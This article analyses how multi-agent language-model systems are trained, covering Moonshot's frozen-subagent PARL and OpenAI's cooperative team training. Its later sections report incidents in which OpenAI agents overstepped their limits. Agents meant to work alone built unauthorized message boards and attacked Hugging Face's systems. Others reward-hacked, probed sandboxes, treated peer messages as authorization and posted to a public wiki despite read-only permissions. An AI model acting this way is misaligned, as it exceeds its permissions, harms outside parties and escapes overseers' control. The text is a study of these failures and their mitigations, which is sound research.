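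The orchestrator can still be penalized for the subagents' mistakes after they are frozen, so the help page overstates the benefit when it says that credit and blame then clearly belong to the orchestrator's decisions. Suppose the orchestrator divides a task perfectly among five subagents, the team needs all five results, and each subagent independently succeeds 90% of the time. The team then succeeds only 59% of the time, and in the other 41% of attempts the orchestrator is penalized despite its perfect plan. This noise averages out over enough attempts.

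The second reason, that joint training can be unstable, is stronger. With frozen subagents, a given brief produces the same range of responses throughout a stage of training, so what the coordinator learned from earlier attempts stays valid. Joint training on a shared reward can also be stable if the gradients are accurate, but accurate gradients are hard to get when dozens of subagents contribute to one score. Moonshot's concern is reasonable, but its report does not include a version with trained subagents, so it's unclear how serious the instability would have been.

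Training the subagents would also have taken more compute, though Moonshot does not give this as one of its two reasons. If ten subagents each used all 100 of their steps on a BrowseComp task, they would take 1,000 steps to the orchestrator's 15. PARL's updates would then cover only about 1.5% of the team's steps. This also limits what such training can do for safety, as discussed in a later section.

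### What a fixed subagent cannot learn

The orchestrator can make up for some of this because it writes each subagent's instructions. If a subagent normally returns long reports, the orchestrator can learn to ask for one line and a source. It can learn to ask for any behavior the subagent already produces reliably on request.

Freezing the subagents is a problem when instructions don't reliably produce the desired behavior. Suppose each subagent fills in one row of a table, and in 5% of rows it can't find the real entry and invents one, even though it was told not to. A table of 100 rows would contain about five invented entries. Because PARL doesn't train the subagents, it can only teach the orchestrator to work around this, for instance by giving every row to two subagents and comparing their answers, which doubles the work.

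A frozen worker can also keep the team from adopting a better way of working. In the first section's example, if the worker fills gaps only 20% of the time, the planner does best by writing long briefs. The team then scores 0.74, when it could reach 0.9 if the worker changed too.

Agent Swarm probably loses less from freezing its subagents than some other teams would, because its subagents report to the orchestrator and don't have to coordinate with one another, unlike the four agents in Jha and colleagues' number task. It is structured more like Wu and colleagues' web-browsing team, where training only the planner worked at least as well overall as training both roles.

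### Newer subagents are not retrained subagents

The subagents come from checkpoints of a developing model, so Moonshot could improve them by switching to newer checkpoints. Doing this repeatedly would only loosely resemble MOAT's alternating training, in which the planner and the grounding agent take turns to learn. MOAT trains the grounding agent on the planner's subgoals, while a newer checkpoint may have become better at searching through solo practice, or changed as a side effect of learning to orchestrate if the same weights play both roles. Neither of these processes adjusts a subagent's behavior according to what would help the team.

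A small invented example shows what can go missing. Let a be the amount of detail the orchestrator expects in reports and b the amount that subagents provide. The team's score is

J(a, b) = 1 − (a − b)² − (b − 1)²

so the two should match, and reports with a detail level of 1 are best. Suppose both start at 0, where the score is 0. The orchestrator already expects exactly what it gets, so ∂J/∂a is 0 and training leaves it unchanged. Copying its setting to the subagents changes nothing either, however often the developer does it.

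If the subagents then take a turn learning from the team's score while a stays at 0, the best value of b is 0.5, which raises the score to 0.5. On the orchestrator's next turn, a also moves to 0.5, and the score rises to 0.75. Further turns bring the score ever closer to 1. The copying procedure gets stuck because it never uses ∂J/∂b, which is 2 at the starting point.

In a real model, training an orchestrator to write better briefs might also make it better at following them, so copying the weights could help more than it does here. Copying could also do harm. Moonshot's report describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, while those in training ran on intermediate checkpoints, so the orchestrator may have been tested with subagents somewhat different from the ones it trained with.

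### From K2.6 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026, raising K2.5's limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A task that reaches both limits averages about 13 steps per subagent, down from 15 with K2.5. The larger swarm can therefore cover more subtasks, but its subagents don't get more steps each on average.

Verdent reports in a guide to K2.6 that the architecture stayed the same and that the swarm's BrowseComp score rose by 7.9 points, which would bring it to 86.3. It attributes the improvement to further training on long tasks, following instructions and coordinating the swarm, though Moonshot did not disclose the specific changes. Verdent calls BrowseComp the only published benchmark that isolates the swarm architecture. But K2.6 may also be better at searching, which would raise the team's score even if the orchestrator delegated no better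 than before. Zhang treats the figures of 300 and 4,000 as a description of what the product can run, not as evidence about how Moonshot trained it.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Agent Swarm's next base model, which came out in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time, and a context window of a million tokens. That window is about four times as large as the one in K2.5's tests, so a single K3 agent should run out of context less often. If much of the swarm's earlier advantage came from extra context, its lead over a single agent could shrink on tasks of the same size.

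Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a guide to the K3 version, still names PARL as the training method and gives the same limits as for K2.6. The help page quoted earlier still states that only the orchestrator learns, but it also repeats K2.5's speed figures, so it may be describing the original system. The abstract of the K3 report mentions reinforcement learning on agentic tasks of up to a million tokens, but not the swarm. Moonshot therefore probably still froze the subagents when it trained K3.

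In an example from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 used more than 20 subagents, far fewer than the maximum, to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events in parallel and help produce seven visualizations and a literature review. Moonshot has since trained K3 further and presented the result as K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported especially large improvements on repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Subagents need these skills too, so a better base model can improve a team with frozen subagents without any joint training.

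### Small coordinators for other companies' models

Moonshot chose not to train its subagents, but developers who build teams from other companies' models often have no choice, because they can't change the weights. NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters to call on search tools, specialized models and much larger general models such as GPT-5. It rewarded the orchestrator for answering correctly, keeping cost and time down, and following the user's preferences among tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the team scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5.

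K2.5's orchestrator mostly has to learn to find parts of a task that copies of a similar model can do at the same time. NVIDIA's has to learn which model or tool is good enough for the next step, and when an expensive one is worth paying for. Critical steps would be a poor measure of how well it does this, because a call to a cheap model counts the same as a call to an expensive one.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has trained coordinators in two ways. *Trinity* (2025) uses a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters, with a small added component, as the coordinator. On each turn, the coordinator picks one of several larger models and assigns it to think, work or verify. Sakana trained only the coordinator, not the larger models, and did so without gradients. It used an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of the coordinator's adjustable parameters and favors those that score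 well.

Sakana's *Conductor* (2025) is closer to K2.5's orchestrator. The 7-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to write instructions for the workers and to decide which of them see one another's results. Sakana varied the set of available workers during training, so the coordinator could not rely on how one particular team behaves. This should make it easier to replace a worker with a newer model, but it may also make the coordinator less well suited to any single team, because the best instructions for one worker can be wrong for another.

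## Mid-2026: OpenAI trains agents to work together

OpenAI has gone further than Moonshot by training several agents to cooperate on the same task, so training affects how the agents interact with one another as well as how a coordinator assigns work. Most of the public detail comes from two documents OpenAI published after a security incident in July 2026 and from a September interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown.

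### Isolated agents and communicating agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents are supposed to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. For "some fraction of samples", OpenAI lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a particular collaboration tool. A model with the tool can decide whether to launch subagents, and it launches only a small number.

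Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some training environments contain several agents working together, and that OpenAI deliberately trains them to be highly cooperative, according to a Chinese account of the interview, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026). The goal is for the agents to be, in effect, completely aligned with each other. Another Chinese account, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己”* (许), reports that Brown suspected the habit of cooperating had carried over to agents that OpenAI was testing alone.

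Training agents to cooperate also avoids the strange behavior that Brown had expected from Go-style self-play, because the agents are on the same side.

OpenAI was probably training models to work together by the spring of 2026. The research models involved in the July incident began reinforcement learning in May and June, and OpenAI traces some of their behavior to multi-agent training. OpenAI first told customers about the results on 26 June, when *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced ultra, a mode that uses subagents to speed up complex work. Brown considers GPT-5.6 the first OpenAI model with a real multi-agent system.

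### What the reward might be

OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewards these agents, how it assigns credit among them, or what share of its training involves them. It also has not said whether training updates cover the subagents' actions or only those of the agent that launched them. These details determine whether its method counts as joint training.

The choice of reward affects whether training encourages agents to share information. Suppose four agents work on different parts of a program, and each has a 60% chance of getting its part right. One finds an error in a library they all use. Warning the others would use some of its token budget and lower its own chance to 58%, but would raise each of theirs to 70%. If each agent is rewarded only for its own part, the warning lowers the sender's expected reward from 0.60 to 0.58, so training would discourage it. If all four receive the average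 of their results, the warning raises everyone's expected reward from 0.60 to 0.67, so training would encourage it.

The technical report says only that collaborating was beneficial in multi-agent training. A shared reward would make collaboration beneficial, but individual rewards sometimes can too. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents with individual rewards stopped sharing their numbers in one task, but when exploring a maze they kept sending reports that helped everyone. OpenAI could therefore have used a shared reward, or individual rewards in environments where agents regularly need something from one another.

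OpenAI may instead score the team but reinforce only the main agent's actions, as Moonshot does. The warning in the example would then not be directly reinforced if a subagent sent it. This fits less well with Brown's account of training the agents to cooperate with one another, although it would still teach the main agent to communicate. OpenAI most likely trains the agents jointly, with shared weights and some form of team reward, but its statements do not establish this.

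Whatever the reward is, the model learns from a mixture of team tasks and solo tasks. If both kinds update one set of weights θ, the overall objective can be written as

J(θ) = (1 − f) · J_solo(θ) + f · J_team(θ)

where f is the share of training samples in which agents can communicate. J_solo and J_team are the expected rewards on the two kinds of sample. A small f does not necessarily mean that teamwork has a small influence, because a team can write far more text than one agent. Suppose 5% of samples use a team of four. If each member writes as much as an agent working alone, those samples supply 17% of the tokens. If the team as a whole writes only twice as much as one agent, they supply about 10%. How much influence those tokens have depends on how the training software averages over them, which OpenAI has not disclosed either.

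OpenAI doesn't intend to keep rewarding cooperation unconditionally. After the incident, it began building reinforcement learning environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions. It also plans more training to prepare agents for attempts to manipulate them through unverified channels. Models trained this way would have to learn whom to cooperate with as well as how to cooperate.

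### Messages instead of a fixed chain of command

Brown says that in most agent teams, subagents only return results to a coordinator, as in Anthropic's Research feature in 2025. Brown sees two problems with this. Subagents with related tasks usually can't talk to each other, so each has to work everything out for itself. And a subagent that doesn't understand its instructions must either ask the coordinator a question, which interrupts the work, or guess, which may lead it to do the wrong work. Developers can add direct links between subagents, but each link makes the framework more complicated.

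According to 林, OpenAI imposes as little structure as possible and gives the agents a few basic tools. The most important one lets an agent send a message to another agent at any time. The message goes directly into the recipient's context.

Suppose a subagent is collecting the revenues of 50 companies and can't tell whether the user wants calendar or financial years. It can send the main agent a question and carry on with companies for which the two are the same. The question enters the main agent's context, the main agent answers, and the answer enters the subagent's context. The subagent then continues with the remaining companies without having to guess or start again.

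This design also suits reinforcement learning. A message is more text written by the sender, so training can make it more or less probable, like any other action. For the recipient, it is an observation, like a search result. If the agents share a team reward and training updates all of them, it can reinforce both a useful question and a useful answer without a separate mechanism for communication, although the credit assignment problem remains.

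Patel asked about hierarchies that had appeared among the agents, including some with what looked like middle managers. Brown said that the agents worked out how to organize themselves. But OpenAI gives them some reasonable starting assumptions about how to communicate, and the model has also learned about organizations from a huge amount of human writing.

OpenAI's products retain a little more structure. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's guide for developers who use its Responses API, describes a root agent that can create a tree of subagents. All the agents share the same model and tools, and the root agent writes the final response. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) names three of the tools, which create a subagent, give it a follow-up task and send a message. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding program, had supported subagents since early 2026, but a program on the user's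 side handled routing, waiting and collecting results. The newer system runs the subagents on OpenAI's servers and leaves more of the coordination to the model.

Developers can still prescribe a division of labor. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide to its separate Agents API gives an example in which the user requests exactly two subagents, each to review one set of release notes. The guide recommends keeping short tasks and dependent steps with the main agent, and warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes. This is close to the advice Cognition and Anthropic gave in 2025, so training agents to communicate has not made every task suitable for a team. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* also recommends using subagents to break complex tasks into independent pieces.

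### Ultra mode with one, four and 16 agents

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July. Ultra mode runs four agents by default, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares it with a single agent running Sol, the largest model in the family:

| Test | One agent | Four agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
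| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The gains are only two or three percentage points, though the single agent had little room to improve on the first two tests. OpenAI emphasizes speed more. On all three tests, a team reached better scores in less time than one agent. OpenAI also ran 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro.

In the interview, Brown said that, as a rule of thumb for some of these tests, four agents can finish in half the time one agent needs. The total cost doubles because four agents each work for half as long. Sixteen agents follow a similar pattern but are slightly less efficient.

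If the four agents had divided the work perfectly, each would have needed only a quarter of the time a single agent needs, and total token use would have stayed the same. The team used twice as many tokens as a single agent, so half of them went to things a single agent would not have needed, probably a mix of duplicated work and communication. Brown attributes the lower efficiency to the fact that no single agent has all the context.

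Brown said that web research splits up extremely well and mathematics fairly well, but he suspected that writing a novel would hardly benefit from multiple agents. In *Noam Brown*, the transcript published by Patel (2026), he summed up multi-agent work as "a way of scaling test-time compute in parallel instead of purely serially". A single agent could use as much compute by thinking for longer, but eventually the user would have to wait too long.

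The speed figures are estimates that OpenAI simulated from the behavior of its models in production, assuming fast processing. For teams, it measured the root agent's running time, while the token and cost totals include every agent.

Like Moonshot's results for K2.5, these comparisons show the benefit of using a team, but not of training agents to work together. OpenAI's announcement does not include results for a team running on a version of the model without that training.

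### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the team worked.

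On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous problems. The agents ran on an internal model that was still in training and was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest named model at the time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

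OpenAI's staff intervened several times during the run:

- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in approximately 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They switched the agents to a more fully trained version of the model when it became available.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

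That group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, out of about 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages across all the problems.

The agents had been trained to cooperate, but they also relied on a lot of outside coordination. They organized themselves within each group, while people decided which problems deserved more agents and Codex carried ideas between groups. In this respect the run resembled the assembled teams of 2025, which also got much of their structure from engineers and software.

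Averaged over 10,000 agents, the Navier–Stokes totals come to 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or about three messages an hour. That is roughly 48,000 tokens of output for every message. These averages are rough, because agents joined at different times and some of the work may have taken place in other groups, but they suggest that the agents spent most of their effort working rather than messaging each other.

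The agents could not have sent every message to the whole group. If they had, each agent would have received 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, more than eight every second. Even at 50 tokens each, the messages would have added up to 135 million tokens, about ten times as much text as the agent itself wrote. Agents in a group this large have to be selective about whom they contact, and a hierarchy is one way to do that. OpenAI has not published which agents contacted which.

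OpenAI's technical report mentions only a small number of subagents in settings where models use the collaboration tool. If the internal model trained in teams of similar size, what it learned about cooperating still worked in the run, where the group was hundreds or thousands of times larger. By contrast, Jha and colleagues' small models struggled to share numbers in teams four times as large as those they had trained in. But OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the teams the internal model trained in, and its staff may have compensated for some coordination failures during the run.

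### Less than a tenth of the credit

Brown thinks the main reason for the result was that OpenAI had trained a very strong general model, which could also work for a long time and think in parallel. According to 林, Brown would not give even 10% of the credit to multi-agent methods. He thinks they attract more attention than they deserve because they are new and eye-catching.

Brown's view is an informed judgment, not a measurement, though it is more credible because he works on multi-agent systems and has little reason to play them down. OpenAI has not run an ablation at this scale, in which it would remove or change one part of the system to see how much the result depended on it. Brown told Patel that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling". OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and he noted that doing so would provide only one data point.

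The published evidence is compatible with very different estimates of how long a single agent would have needed to find the proof. If four times as many agents always work twice as fast, as in Brown's example, ten thousand agents would be 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. If that pattern held only up to 16 agents and adding more didn't help, a single agent would have needed about two weeks. If the work had divided perfectly among all ten thousand, it would have needed a century. These estimates all assume that a single agent could have found the proof eventually.

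They also show why dividing the credit by percentage can be misleading. A weaker model might never have found the proof, no matter how many agents it ran, and a strong model working alone might have taken longer than anyone would have waited. Finding it in 88 hours could have required both the strong model and the team.

Cost is the main obstacle to finding out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million. Testing teams of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each would cost many times that.

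Brown suggested studying teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents first and looking for a trend. Such a study seems affordable. The Euler problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. If they wrote at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, a run of that size would cost around $37,000 at Astra's prices. OpenAI could repeat the run with messages switched off, to measure the value of communication, and again with a model that had never trained in teams, to measure the value of that training. It would need problems whose solutions the models had not already seen.

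The Navier–Stokes run shows that a very large team of agents can do useful work together when people and software help direct it, but not how much the agents' joint training contributed.

OpenAI has nevertheless made teams of agents a central part of its products. At its developer conference on 29 September, it introduced Dots, agents that can work around the clock, and described a future in which several of them work as a team for one user.

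### Where other developers fit

Moonshot is still the clearest example of one-sided training. OpenAI's approach is closer to joint training, probably with shared weights. The evidence for this is weaker than for Moonshot, whose technical report gives the form of the reward and identifies which agents' actions are updated in training.

It is less clear whether Anthropic trains its agents together. Its Research feature was an assembled team in 2025, but newer Claude models may have been trained differently. Zhang's survey found a gap in the public material on Claude Code in May 2026, but such a gap is weak evidence that a company doesn't train agents together. The survey found the same gap for OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI's statements in August and September have since indicated that it trains its models to work together.

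The descriptions of Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent covered earlier also fit more than one design. Placing the 2026 models from Google, xAI or Meta in this range would require knowing what their training scored and which agents' actions it updated.

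## July 2026: cooperation appears among agents meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's computer systems, mostly to learn how to pass the test. OpenAI believes the cooperation began as a side effect of its multi-agent training.

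If that is right, joint training can change how agents behave far outside the teams they trained in. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation and a shorter outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

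### A team that nobody designed

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things.

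No developer had assembled these agents into a team by giving them roles or connecting them with software, and OpenAI had not trained them as a team. There was no score for the group's result, and the July runs were evaluations, so nothing the agents did there changed their weights. In the research model's official team training, by contrast, a few agents worked on one task with an approved tool.

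The research model had probably also had some unplanned practice at cooperating. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found the note and left their own. The research model trained while this improvised message board existed. If each agent was still rewarded for its own task, part of the training accidentally resembled Jha and colleagues' experiments with individual rewards.

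OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, which erased the messages. On 8 July, agents set up a new board using a different method. They couldn't read the old messages, so either they came up with the idea on their own or their training had made them more likely to think of it.

### How 1,200 agents divided the work

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed other agents using the same software store and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

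The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger token budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing.

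The agents developed rules as they went along, including ways to put a hold on an action or veto it. Some set up personal mailboxes, and at least two appear to have had the idea independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

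All of this happened in about four days, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The agents learned the rules by reading one another's messages, so a group can develop a good deal of structure without any gradient update.

### Why the agents joined, and whose permission they wanted

An AI-assisted analysis covered 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

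| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn how the test was scored | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore had a selfish reason to join, since they hoped to pass their own test. But many also shared discoveries that could not help them. One agent with a very large remaining budget at first objected to sacrificing its run for an experiment, then agreed after others urged it to. It reasoned that its chance of passing was already close to zero, so it may have thought it had little to lose.

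The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this message as authorization and continued.

Deferring to other agents sometimes prevented harm. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to do so.

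### What six days of review could establish

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read and classify most of the material. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them. The reviewers did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, so the numbers in the table above are rough. The totals for agents and messages are more reliable because they come from a copy of the board and from transcripts that the reviewers checked against it.

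The review says little about training. OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded how the behavior arose, and redacted some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers could not run the model. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions, but the reviewers could not follow up on it.

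Outside critics objected to these terms. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that review groups depend on a company's goodwill for future access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### OpenAI's explanation

To find out where the behavior came from, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the reasoning and actions recorded in earlier training runs. In rare cases, agents without the collaboration tool had found other ways to work together. This usually began when one agent saved a note for itself or tested part of the system. Another agent came across the note, realized others were present, and used the same place to contact them.

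OpenAI believes this began when agents generalized from training with the collaboration tool, where working with others helped. Training then reinforced the behavior. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became much more common.

This pattern is better evidence for reinforcement than for generalization. If team training had steadily strengthened a general urge to communicate, the overall rate would probably have risen too. A reward for finishing tasks would instead favor the exchanges that helped agents finish them, which would often be the more serious ones. The constant overall rate is still compatible with generalization if the habit carried over before the measurements began, but the graph doesn't show where the first cases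 came from.

OpenAI names three other causes of the July incident. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library during training found the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded, which made similar cheating more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more frequent during training.

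Another cause is persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Being stuck gave agents a reason to look for help, though it doesn't explain why they also helped others.

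The last cause is that agents adopted one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials or access that might be useful to the group. As a result, a great deal of work was based on a mistaken belief. Most of the agents already had the correct hidden text, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject the text because they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

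### Could the habit have come from somewhere else?

Willison suspected in August that the key to the incident was that it began while OpenAI was training a new model. Reward from the solo tasks could have taught agents to use a message board even if OpenAI never trained them in teams. An agent that posts a question, gets a useful answer and then succeeds will become more likely to post questions.

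Reward for solo tasks explains asking for help better than giving it. Answering uses the sender's tokens and usually helps only the recipient. Helping another agent with the same task could also reduce the sender's reinforcement if the training software compares attempts, as GRPO does. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt's reward is 0.75 above the average. If it passes the answer to one of the others, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its reward is only 0.5 above the average. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it compares attempts in this way.

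The unrewarded help on the board is therefore some evidence for OpenAI's view, since a team reward would reinforce helping. The evidence isn't strong, because agents can also keep helping under individual rewards, as they did in Jha and colleagues' maze. An agent on the July board could also have expected that answering questions would keep the board useful to it.

The cooperation may also have come from human writing. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from a huge amount of text, including forums where strangers answer questions and stories in which people make sacrifices for a group. The July agents' mailboxes, vetoes and signatures closely resemble human conventions. But human text alone doesn't easily explain why serious cases became more common during reinforcement learning, unless the model was getting better at finding ways to communicate.

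An ablation could separate these explanations. A developer would train several versions of a model that differ in only one respect, give each version's agents separate tasks that they cannot solve, and leave a harmless shared folder within reach. The explanations predict different results:

| Change to training | If the habit comes from team training | If it comes from reward on solo tasks | If it comes from human text |
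|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the team tasks | much less cooperation | little change | little change |
| Keep the team tasks, but block all contact during solo tasks | little change | much less cooperation | little change |
| Stop before reinforcement learning | little cooperation | little cooperation | cooperation already present |

The causes may also reinforce one another, so a fourth version with neither team tasks nor contact during solo tasks would be useful. If removing either team tasks or contact during solo tasks nearly eliminated the behavior, team training may have introduced it and solo rewards may have made it common. The version without reinforcement learning would be the hardest to interpret, because it might fail to cooperate only for lack of skill with the tools. The experiment should also count answers separately from questions, since solo rewards explain why agents ask questions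 more easily than why they answer them.

OpenAI's two documents report no such ablation. GPT-5.6 Sol cannot provide the missing comparison, because OpenAI built a multi-agent mode around it and probably trained it in teams too. It is also unclear how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so Sol's small share of the group does not mean that it was less likely to cooperate. The research model itself cannot be tested for now, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July and locked away its weights.

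OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company knows far more about the training than anyone outside it. But the published evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, that reinforcement learning made serious unauthorized cooperation more common in at least one run. It does not show that team training was necessary.

### A second group, on a German wiki

In September, independent researchers reported that agents had been using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. An OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents belonged to the company, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). Nolan writes that after Reuters reported on the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as a case of misalignment.

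The agents had a web-research task that allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' count of 18,000 posts, which the agents used mainly to help one another with the task. They posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. One agent could use several names, so this is not a reliable count of agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent directed the others to a backup page. The researchers later found similar activity on at least 12 more websites. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

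The wiki makes it less likely that July's cooperation was specific to one cybersecurity test, because looking up information is a much more ordinary task and the agents used a different channel. But it doesn't show why the agents cooperated, since both groups came from the same company and may have had similar training. Similar cooperation among agents from a developer that had never trained models in teams would be evidence against the idea that team training is necessary.

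OpenAI disclosed two more cases of unauthorized communication on 17 September, under a new policy for reporting misaligned behavior. In one, agents used the company's software store to share progress and ask for help. One agent read there that others had found its task impossible and concluded that its own answer was probably incomplete, which shows that agents can also use a channel to decide when to stop. In the other case, agents told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites when they could not reach one another's files (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

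### The same weights with a different harness

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The July agents had run with a simple, general system prompt and without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt can reduce the rate of these compromises by a factor of more than 100. It gives a similar figure for the Codex harness in its technical report, but describes those experiments as preliminary.

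This can happen without any change to the weights. Instructions and software largely determined whether the model acted on any tendency it had learned in training. The weights still matter, because a system prompt works only if training has taught the model to follow it. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together and did not publish the underlying counts, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

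The test also measures whether agents compromise computer systems, not whether they contact one another, so agents with the production prompt might still share answers on a message board. A hundredfold drop for each agent does not guarantee a hundredfold drop for a large group, because one agent's discovery can draw in many others. At the height of the July attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

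Suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. At least one will almost certainly do so. If the harness cuts each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one will. The harness might also make the other agents less willing to join, which would further reduce the damage. OpenAI could measure this by running whole groups under the production harness.

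### Changes to multi-agent training

Besides the environments that teach distrust of unauthorized instructions, OpenAI is developing others that train agents to stay within their task and permissions, even when they encounter persuasive peers or exposed credentials.

OpenAI is also making changes to address the other causes. It is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that can earn reward by reporting that a task is impossible has less reason to look for help where it isn't allowed to. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening in a training run when it detects misaligned behavior. Under its new response procedures, unauthorized coordination between agents, or between separate runs, will be a possible reason to escalate.

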